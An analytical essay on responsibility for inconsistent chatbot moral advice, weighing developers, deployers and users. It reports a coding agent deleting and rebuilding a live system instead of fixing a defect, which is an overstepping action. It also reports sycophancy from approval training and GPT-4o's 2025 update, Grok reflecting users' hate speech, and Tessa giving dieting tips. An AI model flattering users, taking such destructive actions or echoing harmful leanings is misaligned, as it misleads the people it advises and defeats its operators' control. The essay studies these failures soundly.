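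A separate harm is most likely to arise when both sides of a dispute ask for advice. If the family-advice app sides with whichever brother is typing, each may become surer that he is right and less willing to apologise, and each can cite the same app. A consistent app might be wrong about the loan, but it would give both brothers the same answer, so one of them would have a reason to give way. Researchers could test this by recruiting both parties to real quarrels, giving some pairs a chatbot that sides with whoever is asking and other pairs one that gives both people the same verdict, and checking a few weeks later which pairs had made up.

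## The case for holding developers responsible

People who think developers should answer for moral inconsistency point to their control, knowledge and benefit. The developer trained the model behind the family-advice app and chose what to reward in training, while the brothers and the firm that sells the app had no part in training it. The developer can also put the same dilemma to the model thousands of times before release and replace the model afterwards. It earns money when the app sends the model a question.

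Benefit is the weakest of the three. Earning money from a product doesn't show that a company did wrong, though it is a reason for the company to pay for making the product safer. A company that wants users to come back also has a reason to tolerate flattery. Participants in experiments by Cheng and colleagues were more willing to return to a model that took their side, and Askell and Carlsmith, in *Claude's Constitution*, describe Claude as central to Anthropic's commercial success.

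### Novels, video games and chatbots

*The Sorrows of Young Chatbot Users* (Voinea, Register and colleagues, 2026) starts from the principle that people have a duty to avoid acts and omissions that a reasonably prudent person could foresee would contribute to harm. Someone who could have foreseen a harm and taken steps to reduce the risk, but didn't, is to blame for it, whatever the law says. The researchers apply these two conditions, foreseeability and control, to novelists, game developers and AI companies. They chose these groups because they think chatbot users play a game of make-believe, much as readers do.

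After Goethe published *The Sorrows of Young Werther* in 1774, there were reports of more suicides among young men. Goethe had controlled every word of the novel, but he couldn't change the copies already sold or see how each reader took the story. Voinea and colleagues conclude that an author's responsibility is usually limited to basic care while writing. Game developers have more responsibility because they can watch how people play and alter the game after release. Riot Games, for example, used data on players' behaviour in *League of Legends* to identify abuse and intervene.

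A chatbot company controls less of the content than a game developer does, since the user helps to write every conversation. Voinea and colleagues argue that this doesn't make the company less responsible, because it can monitor individual conversations, spot harmful patterns and change the system at any time. When the makers of Replika, a companion chatbot, noticed that it was sexually harassing users, they updated it to reduce erotic role-play. Voinea and colleagues don't require the company to have perfect control, only to take reasonable steps against risks "that fall within its capacity to manage".

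The argument mostly carries over to moral advice. A man who asks whether he wronged his girlfriend isn't playing make-believe, but foreseeability and control matter either way. The stakes are usually lower than in the cases of suicide and violence that Voinea and colleagues had in mind, so reasonable care requires less. Monitoring is also less useful, because an arbitrary verdict doesn't look wrong on its own, as a reply that encourages self-harm does. The problem shows only when someone compares the verdict with the answer to a reworded question, so developers have to test for moral inconsistency to find it.

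Developers can hardly say they didn't know about the problem. Most of Tennant's co-authors work at Google DeepMind, and Anthropic itself found flattery in a quarter of Claude's conversations about relationships.

A company that lets anyone download its model does resemble Goethe, because it can't patch the copies that other people run. So it must meet nearly all of its duties before release. When another firm runs the product, that firm's instructions also shape the answers.

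### How approval training rewards agreement

Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes sycophancy as the pursuit of human approval, which a model can learn without anyone at the company wanting it to.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the company updates the models in ChatGPT. Engineers start with a model that has learned to predict text and train it further on examples of ideal responses. They then use reinforcement learning, in which the model writes responses to a prompt, reward signals rate them, and the software adjusts the model to make higher-rated responses more likely. Among other things, the signals measure whether a response is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it, and their relative weights determine what the model learns.

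Suppose a man asks a model about a quarrel in which he was in the wrong, and the model writes two replies, a candid one that tells him so and a flattering one that clears him. The training signal for correctness scores the candid reply 0.1 higher, while the signal for users' approval scores the flattering reply 0.4 higher. If approval makes up 10% of the total, the candid reply scores higher overall by 0.05 (0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.4). If approval makes up 30%, the flattering reply scores higher by the same margin (0.3 × 0.4 − 0.7 × 0.1). Training repeats this comparison over a great many prompts, so a small but steady advantage can change how the model usually answers.

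Approval can also reward contradiction directly, because each rating comes from one user judging one conversation. If the family-advice app sides with each brother in turn, both may rate it thumbs-up, whereas a consistent app would please only one of them. No single rating would show the developer the contradiction.

This mechanism explains why verdicts follow the user's opinion, but not why some models change their choice when the labels on the options change. Approval also doesn't have to work this way, since a developer could collect ratings from people who have heard both sides.

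### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI rolled out an update to ChatGPT's GPT-4o model on Thursday 24 and Friday 25 April 2025. The new version flattered people and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday OpenAI had noticed a problem. It edited the system prompt that night and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the first of OpenAI's two accounts of the episode.

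According to that account, the cause was too much attention to short-term feedback, and OpenAI planned to give more weight to long-term satisfaction and let users choose among several default personalities.

OpenAI explained more in its second account, published on 2 May. The update had combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including better use of memory, fresher data and a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that these changes together had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

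OpenAI's automated tests had generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers reported that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, but none of its pre-launch tests measured it. The company released the update despite the testers' concerns. It later called this the wrong decision and wrote of users' ratings that "it's ultimately our responsibility to interpret that feedback correctly".

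OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its launch process and to let problems with a model's behaviour block a release even when user trials looked good. It also said it would give hands-on testing more weight, sometimes run an opt-in trial before release, and tell users about the known limitations of even small updates.

Both of Voinea's conditions appear to hold here. OpenAI had foreseen this kind of problem in general terms, and it could have built the missing test beforehand, since it committed to building one within days. Its quick reversal of the update shows how much control it had over the model. But neither account reports how many people acted on bad advice or compares the model's moral verdicts before and after the update, so the episode is better evidence of OpenAI's control than of harm to users.

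OpenAI also admitted that it hadn't fully recognised how many people were using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice. That was a partial excuse in April 2025, but it would be a poor one now.

### What the companies say they are aiming for

OpenAI already had a written policy against sycophancy when it released the update. The policy is part of its Model Spec, a public description of how the company wants its models to behave. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* introduced the current version on 29 October 2026, with the guidance reorganised around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care.

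According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI writes the Spec, sets boundaries and trains its models to respect them. "Developers", OpenAI's word for deployers, direct their applications within those boundaries, and users direct the model within the limits set by both. A new subsection of the Spec covers how a model should use earlier conversations, memories and other context to understand what someone wants. This context could improve moral advice by supplying a relevant fact, or worsen it by merely revealing what the user hopes to hear.

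The writer Zvi Mowshowitz considers the new version of OpenAI's Model Spec close to the old one in philosophy and practice (Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*). If he is right, OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), an explanation of the earlier version from March, is still a fair guide to the company's thinking. OpenAI wrote there that models often work in areas with "no one morally correct answer upon which everyone can agree". It treated truthfulness and objectivity as defaults that a user could change only by an explicit instruction, so they weren't supposed to change with the mood of a conversation. It also wanted specific guidance to reduce variation across similar prompts.

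Mowshowitz's main complaint is that many of the new examples have obvious answers and don't teach a model how to handle difficult cases. That matters here because models' verdicts are least stable in close cases.

Anthropic relies more on judgement. Askell and Carlsmith generally prefer good values and practical wisdom to strict rules, and they accept some loss of "predictability, transparency, and evaluability" as a result. They don't equate good values with a fixed list of correct ones. They want Claude to avoid sycophancy, not to moralise when nobody has asked for ethical guidance, and by default not to share its opinions on contested political topics such as abortion.

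Anthropic also says that clear rules are better than judgement in some cases, such as when individual judgement may not be robust enough. High flip rates are evidence that Claude's judgement may not be robust enough here. A critic could therefore accept Anthropic's approach and still ask for a firm rule that Claude's verdict on a quarrel must not depend on which party is typing.

Anthropic promises to be open about where Claude's behaviour departs from what the company intended, for instance in its system cards. OpenAI says it treats training that teaches a model to depart from the Spec as a serious bug. It also promised not to use system messages in its own products to compromise the model's objectivity on purpose, and not to train models to maximise revenue or time spent on the site at users' expense. A company can keep promises of that kind simply by deciding to, unlike a promise about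 every answer a model gives.

### Answering for a published standard

Creel and Hellman tolerate arbitrary decisions except by employers who had promised to use certain criteria. A published standard for a model resembles such a promise because it invites people to expect certain behaviour. But it is an aim rather than a guarantee, since both companies say plainly that their models don't always meet it.

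Stating an aim is still enough to make a developer answerable for missing it. If a company says that its chatbot should not flatter people and the chatbot does, users can fairly ask what went wrong and what the company is doing about it, even if nobody was careless. OpenAI invites such questions by calling its Model Spec a tool for transparency and accountability, and by saying that a public target helps people tell "whether a behavior is a bug or a feature".

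A developer's obligation comes from its control and knowledge, and a company that publishes no standard may have just as much of both. The obligation can't come entirely from publication, because a developer could then escape it by publishing nothing. A published standard is evidence of what the developer knew. OpenAI couldn't claim in April 2025 that it had never considered sycophancy, because it had written a policy on it.

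A standard also exposes some failures better than others. A chatbot that clears a man because he sounded sure of himself departs from both companies' documents. But if a chatbot tells Sartre's student to go one day and to stay the next, each answer might comply, and only a rule about pairs of answers would catch the inconsistency.

OpenAI has measured how well its models follow the Spec, using 596 short test conversations that cover 225 of the Spec's clauses (Guo and Wolfe, 2026, *Introducing Model Spec Evals*). Another OpenAI model, GPT-5 Thinking, graded each response five times from 1 to 7, and a response counted as compliant if its median grade was 6 or 7.

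| Model | Share of responses that complied |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 72% |
| o3 | 80% |
| GPT-5 Instant | 82% |
| GPT-5 Thinking | 89% |
| GPT-5.3 Instant | 84% |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 87% |

The newer models did better than GPT-4o, partly because the company wrote some of the policies after training the older models. The two-point gap between GPT-5 Thinking and GPT-5.4 Thinking is about 12 conversations, which could easily be chance. Guo and Wolfe warn against taking the absolute scores too seriously, because the scores don't weight prompts by importance or by how often users ask such things. The prompts were simple, everyday requests, and the results predate the October rewrite.

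The test's main limitation for detecting moral inconsistency is that it grades one response to each prompt, so it misses verdicts that reverse when someone rewords the question. OpenAI could fix this by adding reworded copies of the moral prompts and grading the answers together.

Researchers have also begun to check developers against their own specifications. *SpecEval* (2025) concludes that significant gaps remain between what developers promise and what their models do, and gives the GPT-4o update as an example.

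### Nobody can predict every answer

One objection is that a developer can't know what its model will tell a particular user. Models draw their words at random, users write things that no tester imagined, and a server's workload can alter the result. It seems unfair to blame a company for a sentence that nobody there chose or could have foreseen.

Voinea and colleagues reply that a company only has to foresee the general kind of harm. Suppose a million people each ask a chatbot one moral question, and each has a 3% chance of getting a verdict that would have been reversed if they had asked the same question in different words. The developer can learn that 3% rate from a test before release. It can't name the people who will be affected, but if the cases are independent, it can be almost certain that there will be between 29,000 and 31,000 of them.

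A developer may know the rate of inconsistency and still be unable to lower it. Training can reduce one kind of inconsistency and worsen another, as it did in the experiment in *Consistency Is Not Validity*. A developer that tried hard and got that result would be less blameworthy than one that never tested. It would still know about the remaining problem and could tell deployers and users about it.

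Voinea and colleagues also say that if a chatbot keeps causing grave harm despite serious efforts to fix it, the company may have to restrict it or take it off the market. Few disputes about tea or money are serious enough to justify that. A more proportionate response might be to stop a model from giving a one-sided verdict when its answers are split across repeated runs of the same question.

### A few firms deciding for everyone

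The other main objection is that requiring developers to make moral answers consistent gives them too much power. They would have to choose the answers, so a handful of companies would settle moral questions for hundreds of millions of people. Askell wrote most of Claude's constitution. *'I Don't Think Morality Is Objective'* (Sibarium, 2026), an article in the conservative *Washington Free Beacon*, criticises the influence that a few employees' moral views have over Claude. *The Moral Education of an Alien Mind* (Rozenshtein, 2026) compares the arrangement to a private state with one AI system as its subject and Anthropic's own decision-making as the final authority.

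OpenAI has the same worry about itself. It wrote that it would be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level" if it trained models to decide which instructions to obey according to its own view of what is good for society. It prefers models to follow a ranked set of instructions from OpenAI, deployers and users instead.

Developers influence a model's moral answers even when they don't try to, because whatever they reward in training affects those answers. OpenAI didn't intend to teach GPT-4o that angry people are usually right, but for a few days ChatGPT encouraged angry users. Making a company explain how it used this influence is a check on its power, and excusing the company would not reduce that power.

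A developer can also remove some inconsistency without choosing a side. It can train a model to ignore the labels on the options and the order of the arguments, and to give the best case for each answer when a dilemma is close. This approach has limits, because someone must decide which differences are irrelevant. Most people would agree that labels are irrelevant, but a developer that trains a model to disregard a man's certainty that he did nothing wrong has taken a position.

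Consulting more people would spread that authority a little. OpenAI collects public comments on the Spec and has talked about using democratic feedback to shape ChatGPT's default behaviour, but its own staff approve the final text. Letting users choose a chatbot's values would spread authority further, but everyone might end up with a chatbot that agrees with them.

The objection is strongest against a duty to give the *right* answer to contested questions, and much weaker against a duty to keep irrelevant details from changing the answer. The developer of the model behind the family-advice app could have a duty to ensure that the brothers get the same verdict whichever of them is typing, without having to decide whether a man must keep repaying a brother who no longer needs the money.

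## The case for holding deployers responsible

The firm that sells the family-advice app instructed the model to "support the user's point of view", although it knew that customers would ask about relatives who weren't there to give their own side. The model's developer gave no such instruction. People who think deployers should answer for moral inconsistency start from choices like the firm's. The deployer picks the model, writes the system prompt, decides whether the product gives moral verdicts at all, and tells customers how far they can trust it.

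A deployer also knows things that a developer doesn't. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) notes that developers know how their models tend to fail but not how other firms will use them, while deployers adapt the models for the settings where harm occurs. Anthropic can measure how often Claude sides with whoever is typing, but the firm is better placed to realise that two quarrelling brothers may both open its app.

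### Choosing a model and writing its instructions

Some models give more consistent moral answers than others, so a deployer affects the quality of moral advice by choosing a model. *Do Emotions Influence Moral Judgment in Large Language Models?* (2026) tested seven models and found that positive emotions in a prompt made them judge conduct more acceptable, and negative emotions less acceptable. The emotions reversed up to 20% of judgments, and smaller models shifted more than larger ones. People who write about a family quarrel are often upset, so a firm that picks a small model to save money should expect users' emotions to affect its answers.

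The system prompt can then change the verdicts of the model a firm has picked. Many apps give their chatbot a persona, such as a wise aunt or a blunt coach. In *Synthetic Socratic Debates* (2025), personas made GPT-4o blame the narrator of a dilemma more, but made Llama 4 Maverick and Qwen3 blame the narrator less. A firm therefore can't know which way a persona will shift the verdicts until it tests that persona on the model it plans to use.

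The layout of the instructions also affects a model's verdicts. When van Nuenen and Sachdeva put their judging instructions in the system prompt, 78.8% of verdicts placed all the blame on one party. The figure was 71.0% with the instructions in the user's message, and 67.2% when the model had to explain itself before giving a verdict. A firm could therefore unintentionally make its app more one-sided through the way it arranges the prompt.

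*Position is Power* (Neumann, Zafar et al., 2025) tested what happens when a system prompt describes the user. When the system prompt identified the user as a socialist, Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote that centrists claim to be moderate but really help to preserve inequality. When the user gave the same information in their own message, it described centrists neutrally. The paper attributes such differences to where the information appeared. But the system prompt also told the model to answer in a way "true to the nature of this identity", and the user's message didn't, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of placement. In a real product, the deployer would control both the placement and the extra instruction, and the user would see neither.

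A deployer can also tell the model to set out the considerations on a moral question and let the user decide. It would still have to check that the model does this. *From Bias to Positionality* (2026) points out that the values written into system prompts don't always carry through to a model's behaviour.

### Grok's instructions

The chatbot Grok shows how much a few lines of instruction can change a model's answers. On 14 May 2025, it began raising claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to users of the social network X who had asked about something else. Its maker, xAI, blamed an unauthorised change to the prompt that had bypassed the company's review process, according to VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout*. The company promised to publish its system prompts, stop employees from changing them without review, and have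 staff monitor Grok around the clock.

Less than two months later, Grok praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI apologised and traced the behaviour to an update on 7 July that had brought old instructions back into use for 16 hours (quoted in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*, 2025). Its engineers experimented with the instructions to find the harmful lines. One of them told Grok to "Understand the tone, context and language of the post" and reflect these in its reply. xAI concluded that the lines had made Grok reinforce leanings users had already shown, including hate speech.

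A fuller copy of the statement, on the Dutch-language page *Groks instructies*, adds that the cause was independent of the underlying model. This may not be the whole explanation, because PolitiFact reports that xAI had also changed Grok's published instructions a few days earlier, telling it not to "shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect". But both explanations concern instructions, which a company can rewrite in minutes.

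Hate speech is a different failure from an arbitrary verdict on a quarrel, but an instruction to reflect the user's tone is similar to the family-advice app's instruction to support the user's point of view. It also had the effect that a critic of the app would predict. xAI both trains the model and runs Grok, so it had no other firm to blame. The mistakes it described were mostly ones that a deployer could make.

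Instructions can also correct a model's behavior. Later in July, xAI said that when people asked Grok 4 "What do you think?", it sometimes searched for what xAI or its owner, Elon Musk, had said. People often ask for moral advice in those words. Willison found that xAI's fix included a new line in the system prompt requiring Grok to base its answers on its own independent analysis.

### Inviting people to rely on a chatbot

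Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022. Air Canada's website chatbot said that customers could apply for a reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue, even if they had already travelled. The chatbot linked to a page that said customers could not apply after travelling. Moffatt bought two tickets and applied for the discount, but Air Canada refused it.

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims case before British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, the airline argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission", since the chatbot was simply part of the airline's website. It found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and had not explained why customers should check one part of its website against another. It ordered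 the airline to pay 812.02 Canadian dollars, including 650.88 in damages. The tribunal held Air Canada responsible even though the airline had given it no information about what kind of chatbot this was.

Users of moral advice are in a weaker position than Moffatt, because no official page gives the right verdict on a quarrel between brothers. That makes it less reasonable to expect them to double-check, and harder to show that a particular answer was wrong. But if a firm has advertised its app as impartial, anyone can test that claim by giving the app both sides' accounts of the same facts.

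A German court reached a similar conclusion about Google on 28 May 2026. Google's AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries in its search results, had falsely linked two publishers to scams. The court treated the summaries as Google's own content and rejected the company's argument that users should check the facts themselves (The Decoder, *Landmark German ruling declares Google's AI Overviews are Google's own words*, 2026). The ruling is a preliminary injunction, backed by fines of up to €250,000 per violation (PPC Land, *Google loses host privilege for AI Overviews on three grounds in Munich*, 2026). It concerned false facts, and Google is both developer and deployer, so it doesn't settle how two separate firms should share responsibility for a moral verdict.

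### When the product changes underneath the deployer

Most deployers can't see inside the model they use, and someone else may change it without asking them. The National Eating Disorders Association, an American charity, had this problem in 2023 with a chatbot called Tessa. Researchers had designed Tessa to give only prewritten replies, and a company called Cass ran it for the charity for free. In 2022 Cass added a feature that let Tessa compose new answers.

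WYSU's *An eating disorders chatbot offered dieting advice* (2023) reports that the charity was closing its helpline and promoting Tessa when Sharon Maxwell, a consultant who had had an eating disorder herself, tried the chatbot. It told her she could lose one to two pounds a week and should eat 500 to 1,000 fewer calories a day than she burned. The charity took Tessa down less than 24 hours after Maxwell sent it screenshots. The charity said Cass had never told it about the new feature. In a statement in Cheddar's *How chatbots are replacing humans on eating disorder help line*, it said their arrangement left "zero opportunity for generative programming". Cass's chief executive said the change was part of the contract. Both organisations apologised.

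If the charity's account is right, it had less control than it believed. But it had chosen to recommend Tessa to vulnerable people, and in October 2022 it had passed on a complaint about Tessa's advice to avoid "unhealthy" snacks. That complaint was a reason to test the chatbot again, and Maxwell needed only a short conversation to find the dieting tips. *LAAF* (2026), a framework for dividing accountability, distinguishes integrators, who build a product around a model, from deployers, who put it to use. Cass was the integrator and the charity was the deployer, and both were partly responsible.

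Moral advice can change in the same way. In 2024 the news outlet Proof News tested Claude on a dilemma from Anthropic's library of sample prompts, in which a corrupt official offers a journalist a bribe to bury a story. Claude declined to make an ethical judgment when reached through the API, which other companies' software uses. Anthropic then updated the API version, and it advised against taking the bribe. Claude's public app firmly opposed the bribe but suggested offering the official a chance to resign quietly, which Proof News thought might amount to blackmail. The outlet reports a single answer from each, so chance may explain part of the difference. But if a firm had built a product on the API, the product's moral advice would have changed without the firm doing anything.

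Anthropic didn't reply to Proof News's questions. Its commercial terms made it the deployer's "responsibility to evaluate" whether outputs were appropriate. Sayash Kapoor, a researcher at Princeton, told Proof News that developers should at least say which safeguards they provide and which they leave to others. This seems fair, since a deployer can't make up for a safeguard it doesn't know is missing.

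Deployers may also be unable to fix the problems they find. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (2025), which discusses firms that modify other companies' models, warns that these firms may disable safety features by accident or lack the access they need to reduce a risk. It adds that the cost of compliance could drive some out of the market. If several companies have each added hidden instructions, they may be unable to tell whose instructions caused the problem.

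### What deployers can do without seeing inside the model

A deployer can test a product without access to its workings. Neumann and colleagues had no such access to the six commercial models they studied, but found differences by sending the same requests with different prompts. The family-advice firm could run a set of disputes through its app with and without its system prompt. If the app sides with each brother only when the prompt includes "support the user's point of view", the firm has found the cause and can delete the line. If the app does so either way, the firm can add an instruction against it or switch to another model.

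A deployer can often prevent surprise updates too. The OpenAI and Anthropic models in that study had dated versions, such as gpt-4o-2024-11-20, and a firm that requests a dated version can keep using it while it tests the next one. However, developers eventually retire old versions, and a fixed version can still give different answers to the same text. If a supplier like Cass runs the product, the deployer can insist on a contract that requires notice of any change.

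A firm that logs the model version, the system prompt and the reply can explain an answer afterwards. It can tell the brothers which instruction was in force when each of them asked. But people's quarrels are private, so logging them is risky. Cass refused to describe an earlier incident with Tessa because the details were tied to a user's question. A firm could keep versions and prompts indefinitely, but keep conversations only briefly and with the user's consent.

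The last resort is to withdraw the product, as the eating-disorder charity did. Even a firm that can't afford to test its app's moral verdicts can choose not to sell them. In New York City, journalists found that MyCity, the city's chatbot for small businesses, was giving inaccurate and illegal advice. According to Proof News, the city left it online and added a more prominent warning not to use it for legal or professional advice. A warning like that doesn't help much when the product's purpose is to give advice.

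### Reasonable care over moral answers

Whatever the law requires of deployers, a firm that claims to have taken reasonable care needs evidence about its own product, and the developer's test results aren't enough. *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (2026) cites earlier work showing that identical prompts can get different responses through an API and in real users' sessions, because chatbots adapt to the user. The firm should therefore test the finished app with its system prompt, memory and usual settings.

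Rewording questions in the obvious ways would also miss some faults. *Framing Instability in LLM Ethical Stance* (2026) warns that a model can seem robust to paraphrasing and formatting while its moral stance still depends on whether a statement is phrased positively or negatively. A reasonable set of tests would include at least these:

| What the firm changes | What it should find |
|---|---|
| Nothing: it sends the same text several times | The verdict rarely changes, and the rate gives the noise floor |
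| Which party is typing, with the facts fixed | The app blames the same person both times |
| The viewpoint, the order of the facts or the emotional tone | The verdict changes no more often than the noise floor |
| "Should I repay him?" to "Should I refuse to repay him?" | "Yes" becomes "no", so the advice stays the same |
| A fact that matters, such as the brother needing the money for rent | The verdict changes where it ought to |
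| The model version or a line of the system prompt | The earlier results still hold |

The number of test cases also matters. Suppose the firm writes 300 disputes, has each party describe the same facts to the app, and finds no reversed verdicts. If the true reversal rate were 1%, this result would occur only about 5% of the time (0.99³⁰⁰), so the firm could be fairly confident that the rate is lower. With no reversals in 30 disputes, the firm could be similarly confident only that the rate is below about 10% (0.9³⁰ is about 4%). The test should also include close cases about as often as customers bring them.

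Some reversals will remain, and the firm should decide before testing how many it will accept and what it will do about the rest. *LAAF* argues that documentation, monitoring and incident review must continue as long as a product is in use, so the firm would repeat its tests after each update and look into complaints. If the brothers still got opposite verdicts, the firm would owe them an explanation, but it could reasonably deny having been careless.

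## The case for holding users responsible

The family-advice app told one brother that he could stop repaying the loan, but it had no control over the payments. He stopped them himself, when he could have kept paying, phoned his brother or taken a day to think. People who hold users responsible argue from this that a competent adult who acts on advice is still responsible for the act, whether the advice came from a priest, a magazine or a chatbot. On this view, the brother who missed his rent can complain about the man who owed him money before he complains about any company.

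Leaving the decision to the app was itself a decision, and the man is responsible for it, just as someone who tosses a coin to decide whether to keep a promise is responsible if they break it. It was also not obviously a good decision, since the app had no input from his brother.

Users also help produce the answers they get. If the man mentioned his brother's good salary and left out the rent, the app judged an easier case than the real one. This argument covers only effects that a user could foresee. Anyone can see that leaving out the rent might change the answer, but few people would guess that declaring themselves innocent could lead a model to judge against them, as happened to the man who questioned his girlfriend's Earl Grey.

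### What users agree to

The companies tell users to check the models' answers. Under OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026), users "must evaluate Output for accuracy and appropriateness" and use it at their "sole risk". Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) tells users not to rely on Claude's answers "without independently confirming their accuracy". Both companies also cap their liability to a user, as far as the law allows, at $100 or the user's recent payments, whichever is greater.

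A user who has read these terms can't say that the company promised a reliable verdict. But a company doesn't lose a moral obligation by assigning it to users in its terms. *Large Language Models as Search Engines* (Sadeddine, Maxwell and colleagues, 2025) points out that under such terms, if a model systematically defamed a public figure, the users who had asked about that person would be liable. The paper calls this absurd and concludes that the company offering the model must bear some legal responsibility.

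The instruction to confirm accuracy is also hard to follow when the output is a moral verdict. To confirm that he may stop repaying his brother, the man would have to work out the answer himself, which is what he wanted help with. Another of OpenAI's terms forbids using output about a person for any purpose that could have a "legal or material impact" on them, such as credit or housing decisions. Read literally, this might prohibit the man from acting on ChatGPT's advice about the debt, though OpenAI presumably had lenders and landlords in mind.

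OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) describe the user's position more fairly. They call responsible use "a shared priority" and add that the company's rules don't replace people's own ethical obligations.

### Taking someone's word on a moral question

Some philosophers would criticise the man even if the app had been consistent and right. They object to moral deference, which means adopting a moral view on someone else's word without grasping the reasons for it. In *Deference to Moral Testimony and (In)Authenticity*, Brick compares being told that it is raining with being told that eating meat is wrong. Taking a friend's word about the rain seems as good as looking out of the window, but many philosophers think taking a friend's word about meat is worse than thinking the question through.

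Philosophers disagree about why deferring to others on moral questions seems wrong. Hills (2013) lists several explanations in *Moral Testimony*: there may be no moral knowledge to pass on, testimony may be unable to transmit it, people may have reason to seek moral understanding for themselves, or deferring may damage their character. *Moral Understanding and Cooperative Testimony* describes an explanation that draws on Kant, for whom morality requires people to act *because of* their duty and not merely in accordance with it. A man who keeps repaying his brother only because an app told him to does the right thing, but not because he owes the money.

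Chatbots usually give reasons for their advice, so a user could answer this objection by understanding and accepting those reasons. Many users probably don't, since Krügel and colleagues found that advice influenced people as much without an argument as with one.

Defenders of deference reply that it can prevent wrongdoing. Suppose a man judges quarrels correctly 70% of the time and his aunt 90% of the time. Always following her advice would cut his errors from 30% to 10%, and the people he might have wronged would probably care more about that than about his understanding. *Testimony and Moral Understanding* (2013), a post on a philosophy blog, argues that the value of moral understanding doesn't show that people should generally avoid relying on moral testimony.

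However, this defence works only if he has reason to think his adviser judges better than he does. He has seen over many years how his aunt's advice turns out, but he has no such record for a chatbot, and the company may replace the model next month.

The debate gives people a reason to criticise how users think when they defer blindly. Blaming those users for harm takes a further argument, because the same criticism applies just as much to a man who defers and keeps paying, and he harms nobody.

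### Blame without credit

*Generative AI entails a credit-blame asymmetry* (Porsdam Mann, Earp and colleagues, 2023) argues that people who use text from a language model may deserve full blame when it hurts someone but little credit when it turns out well. On traditional views, a person can deserve blame for a bad outcome they didn't intend if they were reckless or negligent, while credit for a good outcome requires effort, talent or sacrifice. A language model reduces the effort that goes into a text but not the harm that a careless text can do.

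For example, a woman might ask a chatbot to write a message to her sister after a quarrel, then send it without reading it. She can't take much credit for the message's wisdom if it is gracious and the sisters make up, but she is to blame if it accuses her sister of something that never happened, because she could have read it in a minute. This is less unfair than it sounds, since drivers also get no praise for an uneventful trip but are blamed for a crash caused by inattention.

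Porsdam Mann and colleagues mostly discuss text that people pass on to others, such as fake news stories and exam papers, which the user can at least check for errors first. Private moral advice is a harder case. Negligence means failing to take the care a reasonable person would have taken, so the man with the loan was negligent in trusting the verdict only if a reasonable person in his position would have discovered that it was unreliable.

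### How often a user would have to ask

A reasonable person probably wouldn't have discovered the inconsistency, because users normally see only one answer. Suppose again that the model's answer is "you may stop paying" in 85% of runs and "you must keep paying" in the rest. If the man asks *n* times in separate conversations, the chance that he sees both verdicts is 1 − 0.85ⁿ − 0.15ⁿ. That is 56% for five times and 80% for ten. He would have to ask 19 times for a 95% chance, or 59 times if the rarer verdict came up in only 5% of runs.

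A user is unlikely to ask a question 19 times before deciding what to do about a debt, and could not easily automate the task on ChatGPT or Claude. OpenAI's terms forbid extracting output "automatically or programmatically", and Anthropic's consumer terms forbid automated access unless the user has an API key or the company's explicit permission. The calculation also assumes that the answers are independent, but the model's earlier replies affect later ones within a conversation, and an app with a memory may carry them over into new conversations.

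Even 19 identical answers wouldn't show that the verdict was sound, because the model might have given a different one if he had worded the question differently. The verdict might also have changed if the firm had placed its instructions elsewhere in the prompt, and users can't test that.

The comparison with a coin therefore has an important flaw, because someone who tosses a coin knows that chance is deciding. The man with the loan saw one confident reply with reasons attached, and he may not have noticed its influence, just as some participants in the trolley experiment apparently failed to notice the influence on them.

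This is the main objection to blaming users. It excuses the man for not knowing that the app might have said the opposite, but not for cutting off his brother without a phone call, which would have been careless even if the app's advice were perfectly consistent.

### Blaming the nearest person

People may blame the user simply because the user is the easiest person to see. Elish (2019) argues in *Moral Crumple Zones* that the person nearest a machine can protect it by absorbing the blame for a failure they had little control over, just as a car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash.

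In 1979, operators at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant shut off backup pumps during an emergency, and newspapers blamed the partial meltdown on human error. But the control room had no direct indicator of the cooling water level in the steam generator. The operators had to infer it from the level in another tank, which misled them because that tank stayed full. Managers had also ignored recurring trouble with the filters, one of which had clogged that night.

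After a self-driving Uber killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, the local police chief said Uber was probably not at fault and the safety driver might face charges. Investigators then found that the software had failed to recognise the pedestrian and that the car's built-in automatic braking was off while Uber's system was driving. The safety driver may have been looking at her phone, so she may deserve some blame, but not all of it.

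In *The accountability vacuum*, Medsker and Virmani (2026) see the same pattern in a December 2025 failure at Amazon. The company's coding agent, Kiro, was supposed to fix a defect but instead deleted and rebuilt a live system, causing a 13-hour outage. Amazon blamed "user error", because an engineer's permissions had been too broad.

Medsker and Virmani argue that people can genuinely oversee an AI system only if they know what it proposes and why, have time to judge the proposal, and have the power to refuse. Users who get moral advice usually have the time and the power, but they lack information because they can't see the system prompt or the answers that other wordings would have produced. They are therefore more responsible for what they do next than Amazon's engineer was for the outage, but they aren't responsible for the advice being unreliable.

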